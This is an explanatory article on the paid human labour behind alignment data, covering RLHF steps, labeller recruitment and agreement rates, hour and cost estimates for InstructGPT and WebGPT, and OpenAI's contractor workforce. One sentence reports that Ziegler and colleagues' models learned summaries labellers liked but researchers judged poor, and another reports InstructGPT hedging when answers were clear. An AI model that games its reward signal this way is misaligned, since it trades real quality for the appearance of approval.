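# The human labour behind alignment data at frontier AI laboratories

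## What alignment data is and how its labour is counted

Alignment data is the material that developers use after pretraining to make a language model behave as they intend. It includes example answers written by people, comparisons between answers, ratings and written grading criteria. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. That skill alone does not make a model follow instructions or avoid harm, because the next words on a web page are often not what a user wants.

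Paid people write and judge much of the alignment data used by frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. Employers call these people annotators, AI trainers or experts, and the word *labeller* covers them all. Companies rarely say how long the work takes, so outsiders have to estimate it from the number of items and a guess at the minutes each one takes.

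### One prompt from start to finish

Two OpenAI papers document the classic process in unusual detail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes training models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes using similar steps to train the InstructGPT models to follow many kinds of instructions, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

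A labeller reads that prompt, works out what the user probably wants and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the pretrained model trains on thousands of demonstrations until it imitates them. Labellers need more writing skill for this step than for any other, and they also need to know the subject. Common sense and clear prose are enough to answer a career question, but a question about drug interactions requires knowledge of pharmacology. Labellers also had to write the prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, because customers seldom sent instructions of this kind to the older GPT-3.

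Next, the fine-tuned model produces several different answers to the career prompt, and a labeller makes a comparison by deciding which is better. This takes little writing but a lot of careful reading, and the labeller has to apply the laboratory's priorities consistently when an answer is helpful in one respect and bad in another. Those priorities can change between tasks. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the evaluations, labellers also gave ratings of individual answers, scoring overall quality from 1 to 7 and marking whether each answer had faults such as invented facts or harmful advice.

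The comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first answer. If the career answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose the first about 73% of the time.

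Then, in reinforcement learning, the chat model writes a new answer to the prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score includes a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its SFT version. One reason for the penalty, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is to keep the answers from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

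Labellers do no work during the reinforcement learning itself. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts without human labels for that step, so a laboratory can run it for longer without paying for more labelling. The laboratory needs labellers again when it wants fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers, and when it wants to evaluate whether the training worked. The evaluation work is easy to overlook because a count of training items leaves out the hours spent on it.

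A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, for grading an answer. For the career prompt, it might require exactly five ideas, each practical within a month, and forbid advice to resign without savings. A person or a model can then grade any number of answers against the rubric, and the grades can serve as rewards. Writing a good rubric takes someone who can recognise a good answer in the field and explain what makes it good. Such experts also help build RL environments, which are simulated tasks or pieces of software with a way to score success.

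### Who hires the labellers

A laboratory can engage contractors directly and have its own staff select, train and correct them, or it can use a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labellers and sells their work. OpenAI did both for InstructGPT, finding roughly forty contractors on the freelancing site Upwork and through the vendor Scale AI. Its researchers gave candidates a screening test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. A count of labellers' hours leaves out the time researchers spent on these tasks.

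When a laboratory uses a vendor, the vendor takes over much of this management. For the comparison dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, contracted the annotators, obtained their consent and took measures to stop them from using language models to do the work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing companies that manage such work. Anthropic also relies on outside labour, and its Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data.

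Marketplace freelancers take short tasks on platforms such as Prolific, where the buyer sets a rate and the platform adds a fee. Laboratory employees also label data. OpenAI's researchers, for example, compared summaries themselves and hired labellers because their own capacity was limited. Volunteers are unpaid, so their hours do not appear in any wage bill, although the work takes just as long.

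Headcount is a poor guide to hours worked under any of these arrangements. Mercor, a vendor that supplies professionals to the large laboratories, has a talent pool of over 300,000 people, according to the investor-research site Sacra. It has hired more than 100,000 contractors to date, and more than 30,000 are active in a given week. Sacra also cites earlier disclosures that Mercor paid contractors over $2 million a day and that their average earnings were above $85 an hour. Dividing daily payments by hourly earnings gives roughly 23,500 hours of work a day, or about five and a half hours a week for each of 30,000 active contractors. This estimate is rough, because the figures may come from different months and most are lower bounds, but it is far below full-time hours.

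### The formula

A better estimate starts from the work:

Hours = items × judgements per item × minutes per judgement ÷ 60 × allowance

Cost = hours × billed rate

The allowance is a multiplier for training, checking and rejected work. The billed rate is what the laboratory pays for an hour of labour, including the vendor's share.

Suppose a laboratory wants 10,000 comparisons, each judged by three people who take six minutes apiece. That makes 30,000 judgements, or 3,000 hours of work. Multiplying by an allowance of 1.4 raises the total to 4,200 hours. At a hypothetical billed rate of $30 an hour, the laboratory pays $126,000. If the labellers earn $20 of each $30, they receive $84,000.

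Researchers outside the laboratories count labour in the same way. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), each student received 488 documents to annotate at an expected four minutes each, and 104 more at ten minutes each. The total is about 50 hours, so the fixed fee of €912.60 works out at €18.30 an hour. This rate depends on the expected times being accurate and leaves out any time spent on training.

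Each term in the formula can mislead. The number of items depends on what the laboratory counts as an item. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking. This saves time because a ranking contains a comparison for every pair, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons could come from 10,000 separate tasks or from about 280 rankings of nine answers. A ranking takes longer than a single comparison, but surely not 36 times as long, so anyone who multiplies the number of pairs by six minutes may overstate the work many times.

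Minutes per judgement are even harder to find, since few projects report them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a mixture of human and automatic labels, is an exception. Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 over 39 weeks. Each pair took them between ten seconds and five minutes. The total labour could therefore range from about 220 hours, for the lower count at ten seconds each, to 9,750 hours, for the higher count at five minutes each. Without an average time per pair, this forty-five-fold range can't be narrowed. Headcount doesn't help either, because twenty people working full time for nine months would put in about 31,000 hours, more than three times the upper estimate.

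Two small projects with published details give a sense of scale for the allowance, though neither produced alignment data. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for retrieving text and images, an annotator spent an average of ten minutes on each question and a validator spent another four, so checking alone added 40%. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises a Prolific bill for labelling hate speech at £9 an hour, with £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main work. The test and pilot together added 44% to the main work. An allowance of 1.4 is therefore a fair default when a laboratory publishes nothing. It is probably low, since a project that has to pay for training as well as checking could easily exceed it, and difficult material would raise the figure further because more of the finished work fails inspection.

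### Wage and billed rate

On the same Prolific bill, the freelancers earned £234 at £9 an hour, which implies 26 hours of work, and the platform charged a further £77.92. The buyer therefore paid about £12 an hour, £3 more than the freelancers received.

Vendors of expert labour keep a larger share. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue, which is what it bills customers before paying its contractors, at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chat products run. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, and Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.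 Sacra's range for the contractors' share, 60–70%, is consistent with that. At that share, an average wage of $85 an hour would correspond to a billed rate of roughly $120 to $140, so multiplying hours by wages would leave out about a third of what the laboratory spends.

### Why disagreement costs hours

The invented example had three people judge every comparison because labellers often disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the earlier summarisation work, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so hiring experts in the method would not have removed the problem. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a lower rate, 63%, among Anthropic's annotators, which is not far above the 50% expected if two people chose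 between a pair of answers at random. These figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the companies.

Disagreement between labellers also makes their work harder to assess. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no true label for each item, so a manager cannot check a labeller's choice against a correct answer. A labeller who disagrees with the others may be careless or may have different tastes.

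A simple model shows how lower agreement between labellers increases the hours needed. It assumes that each labeller independently picks the answer most people would pick with probability p, which is the same for every pair. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% implies a p of about 0.84, and the majority of three such labellers finds the popular answer 93% of the time. Agreement of 63% implies a p of about 0.75. At that level, a majority of three finds the popular answer only 85% of the time and a majority of five 90%, so seven labellers are needed to reach 93%. Data of the same reliability therefore takes 7,000 hours instead of the example's 3,000, before any allowance.

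Real prompts are less regular than this. On some pairs people split almost evenly, and further votes only measure the split more precisely. A laboratory can also collect one judgement per item, label more items and let the reward model average out the noise, or it can use the hours for clearer instructions and training. Screening alone may not improve agreement much. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened labellers. The test screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and the ability to spot harmful answers, which are worth having even if they don't improve agreement.

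### What the laboratories publish

Laboratories have published item counts more often than any other figure. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, released 64,832 comparisons with their paper. Laboratories disclose hours, wages and total spending much less often, and they sometimes release newer models without item counts.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Three points concern human labour: the source of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and those people's pay, location and protections. These belong to a group of twelve points on data acquisition, on which companies averaged 31%. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for everything that goes into building a model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3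 model, gives OpenAI zero on all three labour points and on the size of the training data. In its own description, OpenAI says only that "human trainers and researchers" provide some of the information.

This secrecy is partly a choice. IBM received all 34 points, and Wan and colleagues conclude that company decisions explain such differences more than market conditions do. However, disclosure is easier for companies that use little human labour. In the 2024 index, several companies gained points by stating that they used none to create their data. Even fewer companies disclosed total costs; only IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, said what their models cost to build. IBM's $10 million includes $2 million for post-training and related experiments, but that figure does not separate labellers' pay from computing costs.

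Researchers who need a price for human comparisons have to make their own estimates. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and model-made data on a fixed budget, took its human cost from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who reported paying crowdworkers at least $60,000. The 2026 paper treats this figure as a replication cost, the plausible cost of commissioning data of that type and scale today, and counts only annotators' labour.

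## OpenAI's forty labellers for InstructGPT

OpenAI published two related papers shortly before the InstructGPT paper, one on summarising Reddit posts and one on answering questions with a web browser. Both include labelling details that the InstructGPT paper omits, including the only published averages from the three projects for minutes spent per item.

### Managing labellers on the summarisation project

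In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained models on human judgements of summaries, and the models learned to write summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent this by supervising their labellers much more closely. They first compared many summaries themselves, then had a few labellers try the task and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.

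The researchers recruited that group through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and after some answers they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with them. They paid labellers by the hour, so labellers had no financial reason to rush.

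For each comparison, the labeller first read the two summaries without seeing the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. They also held office hours and occasional video calls about difficult cases, and dismissed the weakest performers.

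Labellers still agreed with the researchers only about 65% to 85% of the time, depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the pair. Taking the majority view of three labellers tripled the labour but raised agreement only from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more pairs. Removing the labellers with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by only about 1.1%.

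Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours", but give no exact figure. Spread over the 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI released, 2,000 hours would mean just under two minutes each, and 10,000 hours just over nine. They could not afford a similar amount of labeller time for writing good summaries, which a fair test of comparisons against demonstrations would have required.

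### Minutes per item in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. The researchers started with ten freelancers from Upwork, then added 46 contractors from the vendor Surge AI, who were generally highly educated. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand.

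For a demonstration, a contractor researched a question in a special browser, collected quotations and wrote an answer of about a paragraph, which took about 15 minutes on average. For a comparison, the contractor read two answers with their references, judged whether reliable sources supported the claims, and chose the more useful answer. Only that final choice was used for training, and contractors could skip most of the intermediate ratings in nine out of ten comparisons, but a comparison still took about ten minutes.

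The project collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. At the average time for each task, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours and the comparisons about 3,590. The total of roughly 5,140 hours, which excludes trials and checking, is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The five busiest contractors produced around half of the data. If they also worked half of the hours, each of them worked more than 500 hours, while the other 51 averaged about 50.

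These careful procedures may well have made the labellers' judgements better informed, but they did not noticeably increase agreement. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the summarisation project and for InstructGPT.

### Choosing the forty

OpenAI needed labellers for InstructGPT who could handle almost any request a customer might type, including sensitive ones, so Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates from Upwork and Scale AI in four ways.

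- Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

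The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't choose contractors by demographic group, so it instead asked candidates which cultural groups they knew about.

Nineteen of the labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with single respondents from seven other countries. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits these answers only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. Each nationality percentage represents only a few people, and the half of the team that did not respond may have had a different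 makeup.

Of the same nineteen people, seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, although the paper doesn't give the rate, and all were glad to have done the work. About a third found it repetitive. People who had left the project or disliked it were probably less likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence about the whole team.

### Three datasets, two of them labelled

The forty contractors' work went into two of OpenAI's three training datasets. The counts below include validation prompts, which OpenAI kept out of training to check the results, because people had to label those too.

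| Dataset | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | Human work per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,845 | 1,533 | 14,378 | One demonstration |
| Reward model | 10,111 | 40,983 | 51,094 | One ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 47,329 | 47,329 | None |

Without the validation prompts, the totals are 12,725, 33,207 and 31,144.

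Labellers wrote less than the number of demonstrations suggests. Early in the project, they wrote an instruction, such as a request to classify the mood of a tweet, along with several worked examples. Software then built several training items from that one instruction by choosing different examples to show in the prompt. The answers were also short. Half of the answers to labellers' own prompts had 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, which is roughly the length of a sentence.

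A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, minus any ties. Before ties are subtracted, the 33,207 training rankings therefore produced between about 199,000 pairs, if all had four answers, and 1.2 million, if all had nine. The number of pairs, rather than rankings, is the figure to compare with datasets that count pairs, such as Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2.

But pairs from one ranking are less informative than the same number of separate comparisons. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a labeller who misjudges one answer can distort all eight. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted, meaning it fitted those examples too closely and predicted new judgements less well. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a ranking together, which also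 saved computing time because the model had to process each answer only once.

### An estimate of the hours

The paper does not give the total hours labellers worked. The slower of the two estimates below uses WebGPT's averages of 15 minutes per demonstration and ten per comparison, but applies the ten minutes to a whole ranking. The faster one assumes three minutes per demonstration, because most were short, and five per ranking. Both use the default allowance of 1.4.

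| | Faster | Slower |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minutes per demonstration | 3 | 15 |
| Minutes per ranking | 5 | 10 |
| Hours on 14,378 demonstrations | 719 | 3,595 |
| Hours on 51,094 rankings | 4,258 | 8,516 |
| Total before allowance | 4,977 | 12,110 |
| Total with allowance of 1.4 | about 7,000 | about 17,000 |

Fifteen minutes is probably too long for most demonstrations, since InstructGPT's labellers did not have to research their answers on the web. Ten minutes may be too short for a ranking, because the interface that OpenAI published has the labeller rate each answer separately before putting them all in order, which takes a lot of reading when there are nine answers. Rankings make up most of the hours in both cases, so the time per ranking affects the total most. Each additional minute per ranking adds about 1,200 hours, including the allowance.

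At a hypothetical billed rate of $30 an hour, OpenAI would have paid between $210,000 and $510,000. The work would have taken forty people roughly four to eleven weeks full time.

That is surprisingly short. Ouyang and colleagues describe the contractors as working on the task full time, and more than a year passed between the beta release of the first InstructGPT model in early 2021 and the paper in March 2022. Forty people working full time for a year would work about 80,000 hours. The team probably wasn't at full strength throughout, but the earlier estimate also leaves out some work. Labellers evaluated the finished models, and ranking outputs for all 3,196 test prompts once at the assumed speeds would add 270 to 530 hours. They may also have labelled data that never reached the final datasets. The true total could easily be above 17,000 hours. OpenAI may know it, because a screenshot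 of the labelling interface includes a running clock.

### What the labour achieved

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. Training on human data therefore improved the answers, in labellers' judgment, more than a hundredfold increase in size did. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the same training to the 175-billion-parameter model, labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples.

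The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. Most of these customers had been writing for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and found much the same result. The small model had become better than the large one at doing what people asked, but not more knowledgeable. Even the largest InstructGPT model made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

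The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT was trained on a smaller set of examples that resembled customers' requests, and labellers preferred it to both versions almost 80% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

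Ouyang and colleagues describe the cost of alignment as modest relative to pretraining. They measure computing work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the large model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the final reinforcement-learning run took 60, or 1.6%. They conclude that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would be better value than training larger models.

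The percentages cover computing only. The paper says that data collection and experimental runs together also cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but it gives no figure for either. The claim is plausible if the labelling cost a few hundred thousand dollars. It also covers only one project in 2022, with forty contractors and mostly short answers. OpenAI soon expanded its contractor workforce to roughly 1,000.

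### Whose preferences forty people represent

Ouyang and colleagues say that their contractors do not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. The preferences of researchers and customers also counted, since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases, and customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. Those customers were an unusual group too, because they came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

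InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions to labellers caused this unintended habit. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned from the resulting rankings.

OpenAI's researchers answer the problem of representation partly on practical grounds. A small team working full time is easier to talk to, and the quality of the data depended on those conversations. They say the project was meant to show that the method can align a model with a particular group for a particular purpose, and they do not argue that their labellers, their customers or they themselves are the right group. They add that no model could satisfy everyone at once, so developers might build models that adapt to the values of different communities. Developers might also give more weight to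 labellers from a minority when an answer affects that minority.

This defence is reasonable for an experiment but less convincing for a product, and OpenAI was already selling access to InstructGPT models. Customers got models trained on this group's preferences, whether or not anyone claimed it was the right group.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of individual labellers made little difference. The separate group who had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. In another experiment, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned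 preferences that the labellers shared.

However, all of these people came from the same two sources and were willing to do the same kind of work, so the tests are weak evidence about anyone else. The prompts were also mostly uncontroversial. Labellers marked only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for a moral judgement and 7.7% as requests for opinionated content. People from different backgrounds can agree about which short story follows the instructions better and still disagree about abortion or blasphemy. Most rankings were each made by just one contractor, so the data could not show which prompts divided people.

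The screening test may have hidden disagreement too, because it favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Menick and colleagues similarly relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. Selecting for agreement can exclude careful people with different values along with careless ones. Stiennon and colleagues had already warned that researchers' judgements should not be the standard for tasks on which people disagree, and had recommended hiring labellers from the groups that a model would affect. The legal limit on choosing contractors by demographic group made that recommendation hard for OpenAI to follow.

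Whether the filter is a fault depends on what labellers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. If labellers extend the researchers' judgement to more examples than the researchers have time for, they should be chosen for their agreement with the researchers, and forty people may be enough. If their answers are evidence of what users want, the labellers should resemble the users. Authority is the most demanding role, because labellers would decide on behalf of the public how a model should behave. Since labellers are not elected, the paper argues that any such authority would have to come partly from random selection and representativeness, as in a miniature legislature. OpenAI's contractors got the work by applying for a job and passing a test, so they have no such authority.

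Even forty people chosen at random would be a small sample of the public. If the public were evenly split on a question, a poll of forty people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about three for a poll of 1,000. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would be missing from about one in eight such groups of forty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists among the field's open questions how many people are needed to represent a population and whether repeatedly labelling the same kind of material changes a person's preferences. The second question is a particular concern with a small full-time team.

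Headcount can also exaggerate the number of viewpoints in the data, because hiring more people does little for representation if a few of them still do most of the labelling. WebGPT had 56 contractors, but five of them produced half the data, so its mix of views was statistically no broader than that of about 18 people contributing equally. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how the work was divided among InstructGPT's labellers.

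More people would not help much either if their answers don't express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from the wording and context. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is a much larger effect than Stiennon and colleagues saw when they dropped labellers with poor agreement, but the two projects measured different things. A labeller who disagrees with colleagues about summaries can still have firm views, while an inconsistent one may not. The simplest way to find out whether a labeller has a firm view is to ask the same person the same question again later, but OpenAI was mostly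 paying for one judgement per item.

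## OpenAI's roughly 1,000 contractors and its workers in Kenya, 2021 to 2023

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it relied on far more people than the forty labellers who had worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI's papers describe those forty in some detail, but most of the evidence about the larger workforce comes from journalists, who spoke to contractors, job applicants and people close to the company.

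### What Semafor reported

Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, published in Semafor on 27 January 2023, that OpenAI had taken on roughly 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% labelled data. The other 40% were programmers who created data to teach OpenAI's models software engineering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently put the company's headcount at 375, apparently without counting contractors, so OpenAI had hired between two and three contractors for every employee.

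These numbers come from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring practices. Albergotti and Matsakis also quote an outsourcing agency's Spanish-language advertisement for a Python developer to work for OpenAI, and they spoke to a South American programmer who had applied for a job. The advertisement and the interview support the claim that OpenAI was recruiting programmers in Latin America, but not the numbers.

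The original figure was "roughly" 1,000 contractors, which could mean slightly fewer. They were hired over the six months from late July 2022 to late January 2023, so most of the hiring happened in 2022. People sometimes misquote this as "more than 1,000 contractors hired in 2023". Business Insider reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to train its AI in software engineering. This fits the programmers, who made up 40% of the total, or about 400 people, but leaves out the 600 or so who did other work.

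What those 600 people did is unclear. Albergotti and Matsakis explain data labelling as creating large sets of "images, audio clips, and other information" for training AI tools or autonomous vehicles. OpenAI doesn't make autonomous vehicles, so they seem to be defining data labelling in general rather than describing these jobs. Some of the 600 may have written and compared answers, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Others may have described pictures for OpenAI's image generators, and those descriptions would not be alignment data if they were used in pretraining. Anywhere from very few to nearly all of the 600 could have made alignment data.

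### What the programmers did

The programmers' task is better documented, because the South American applicant described the test he had taken. It lasted five hours, and OpenAI didn't pay him for it. For each coding problem, he first explained in written English how he would approach it, and then he wrote the solution. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it, instead of just fixing it.

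As an invented example, suppose the task is to remove duplicate email addresses from a mailing list. The programmer might write that the program should go through the list one address at a time, record each address, and keep only those not already recorded. He then writes the code. If existing code keeps two copies of an address because one begins with a capital letter, he explains that the comparison treats uppercase and lowercase letters as different, and that converting every address to lowercase first would fix the problem.

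OpenAI previously trained its coding models on code scraped from GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software. The code is plentiful, but most of it is finished work. It often doesn't show what somebody had asked for, which other approaches the programmer rejected or why a later version differs from an earlier one. Comments and records of changes explain some of this, usually in short notes for colleagues who already know the project.

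A model that learns from such files becomes good at continuing them. That suits a tool like GitHub's Copilot, which used OpenAI's Codex model to complete lines of code as a programmer typed. Chat users, however, describe a problem in ordinary language and often want an explanation along with the code. Each of the applicant's answers gave the problem, the reasoning and the solution in the order a user would want, and a model could imitate it in supervised fine-tuning. Writing the plan first may also improve the code, because the model then predicts the code from text that includes the plan.

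The applicant thought OpenAI probably wanted a step-by-step record of how a person thinks through a problem. His guess is reasonable, but OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected him when he spoke to Semafor, so he would not have seen the paid work. That work may have differed from the test, and it may have included comparisons of code written by models.

According to Albergotti and Matsakis, the contractors whom OpenAI and other companies hire for this work typically have no computer science degree or advanced coding knowledge. They write the basic code that OpenAI hoped to automate first. They differ from the experienced professionals whom laboratories hired in 2025 and 2026.

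The unpaid test also took labour that would not appear on any invoice. If all 400 or so programmers took a similar five-hour test, they did about 2,000 hours of unpaid work. If five people took it for every one hired, the total was about 10,000 hours, which is within the range estimated earlier for all of InstructGPT's training data. OpenAI had treated WebGPT candidates better, paying them for a trial of a few hours.

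### Turing's programmers and contractors in the United States

Turing, a California company that sells access to part-time software engineers, was one of OpenAI's suppliers of programmers. According to Turing's company history, the arrangement began in 2022, when OpenAI asked it for coding data for ChatGPT.

The Information reported that several of Google's AI managers met Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, one autumn, after learning that OpenAI had been using Turing's programmers for more than a year to check and improve its models' coding. They asked whether Turing's programmers could do the same for Google, whether the job would take 500, 800 or 1,000 of them, and how soon they could start. ChatGPT already had millions of paying customers, so the meeting can't have taken place before the autumn of 2023. OpenAI's arrangement would then have begun in 2022 or not long after, which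 is consistent with Turing's account.

Google's managers were thinking of more programmers than the 400 or so in Semafor's report. A thousand programmers working 20 hours each would work 20,000 hours a week, more than the upper estimate of 17,000 hours for all of InstructGPT's training data. The rush was partly because software engineers were important customers for chatbots. AI developers had also concluded that a model that codes better gives better answers to questions unrelated to software.

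Some of Turing's programmers may be among the 1,000 contractors Semafor reported, since OpenAI was using Turing during the same months and Albergotti and Matsakis don't name the agencies involved, so adding the two groups together could count some people twice. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Turing closes $111M investment* (2025) puts Turing's membership at more than four million developers and other professionals, but Turing recruits from this pool for each project, so the figure doesn't help in estimating how many worked for OpenAI. Revenue is a better sign of how the business grew. By March 2025, Turing was reporting annualised revenue of $300 million, three times the figure of a year earlier, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

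Albergotti predicted in 2023 that the contractors' work would eventually eliminate some coding jobs, which would mean they were helping to automate their own trade. Victor, in *OpenAI’s Latest Model Is a Gift to Coders, Not an Existential Threat*, later asked Siddharth about such fears among engineers, and he took the optimistic view in the title. Siddharth's company makes money by helping to build these models, so he had a clear interest in promoting that view.

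OpenAI also used contractors in the United States. NBC News's *ChatGPT is powered by these contractors making $15 an hour* (2023) describes people who helped improve the chatbot's answers for that wage, without benefits. At 40 hours a week for a full year, they would have earned $31,200. Semafor's report gives Latin America and Eastern Europe only as examples of where the 1,000 contractors lived, so it isn't clear whether they included the U.S. workers.

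### Between 130,000 and 520,000 hours

Nobody has published how long the 1,000 contractors worked. With no count of the items they produced, an estimate has to start from headcount.

If OpenAI hired steadily from zero to 1,000 of these contractors over 26 weeks and nobody left, the average headcount was 500. At 10 hours a week each, the total is 500 × 26 × 10, or 130,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, it is 520,000. These totals need no extra allowance for training and checking, which are already part of a contractor's working week.

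The pace of hiring also affects the answer, as the following table shows.

| Average headcount over 26 weeks | 10 hours a week | 20 hours a week | 40 hours a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 250, if most joined late | 65,000 | 130,000 | 260,000 |
| 500, if hiring was steady | 130,000 | 260,000 | 520,000 |
| 750, if most joined early | 195,000 | 390,000 | 780,000 |

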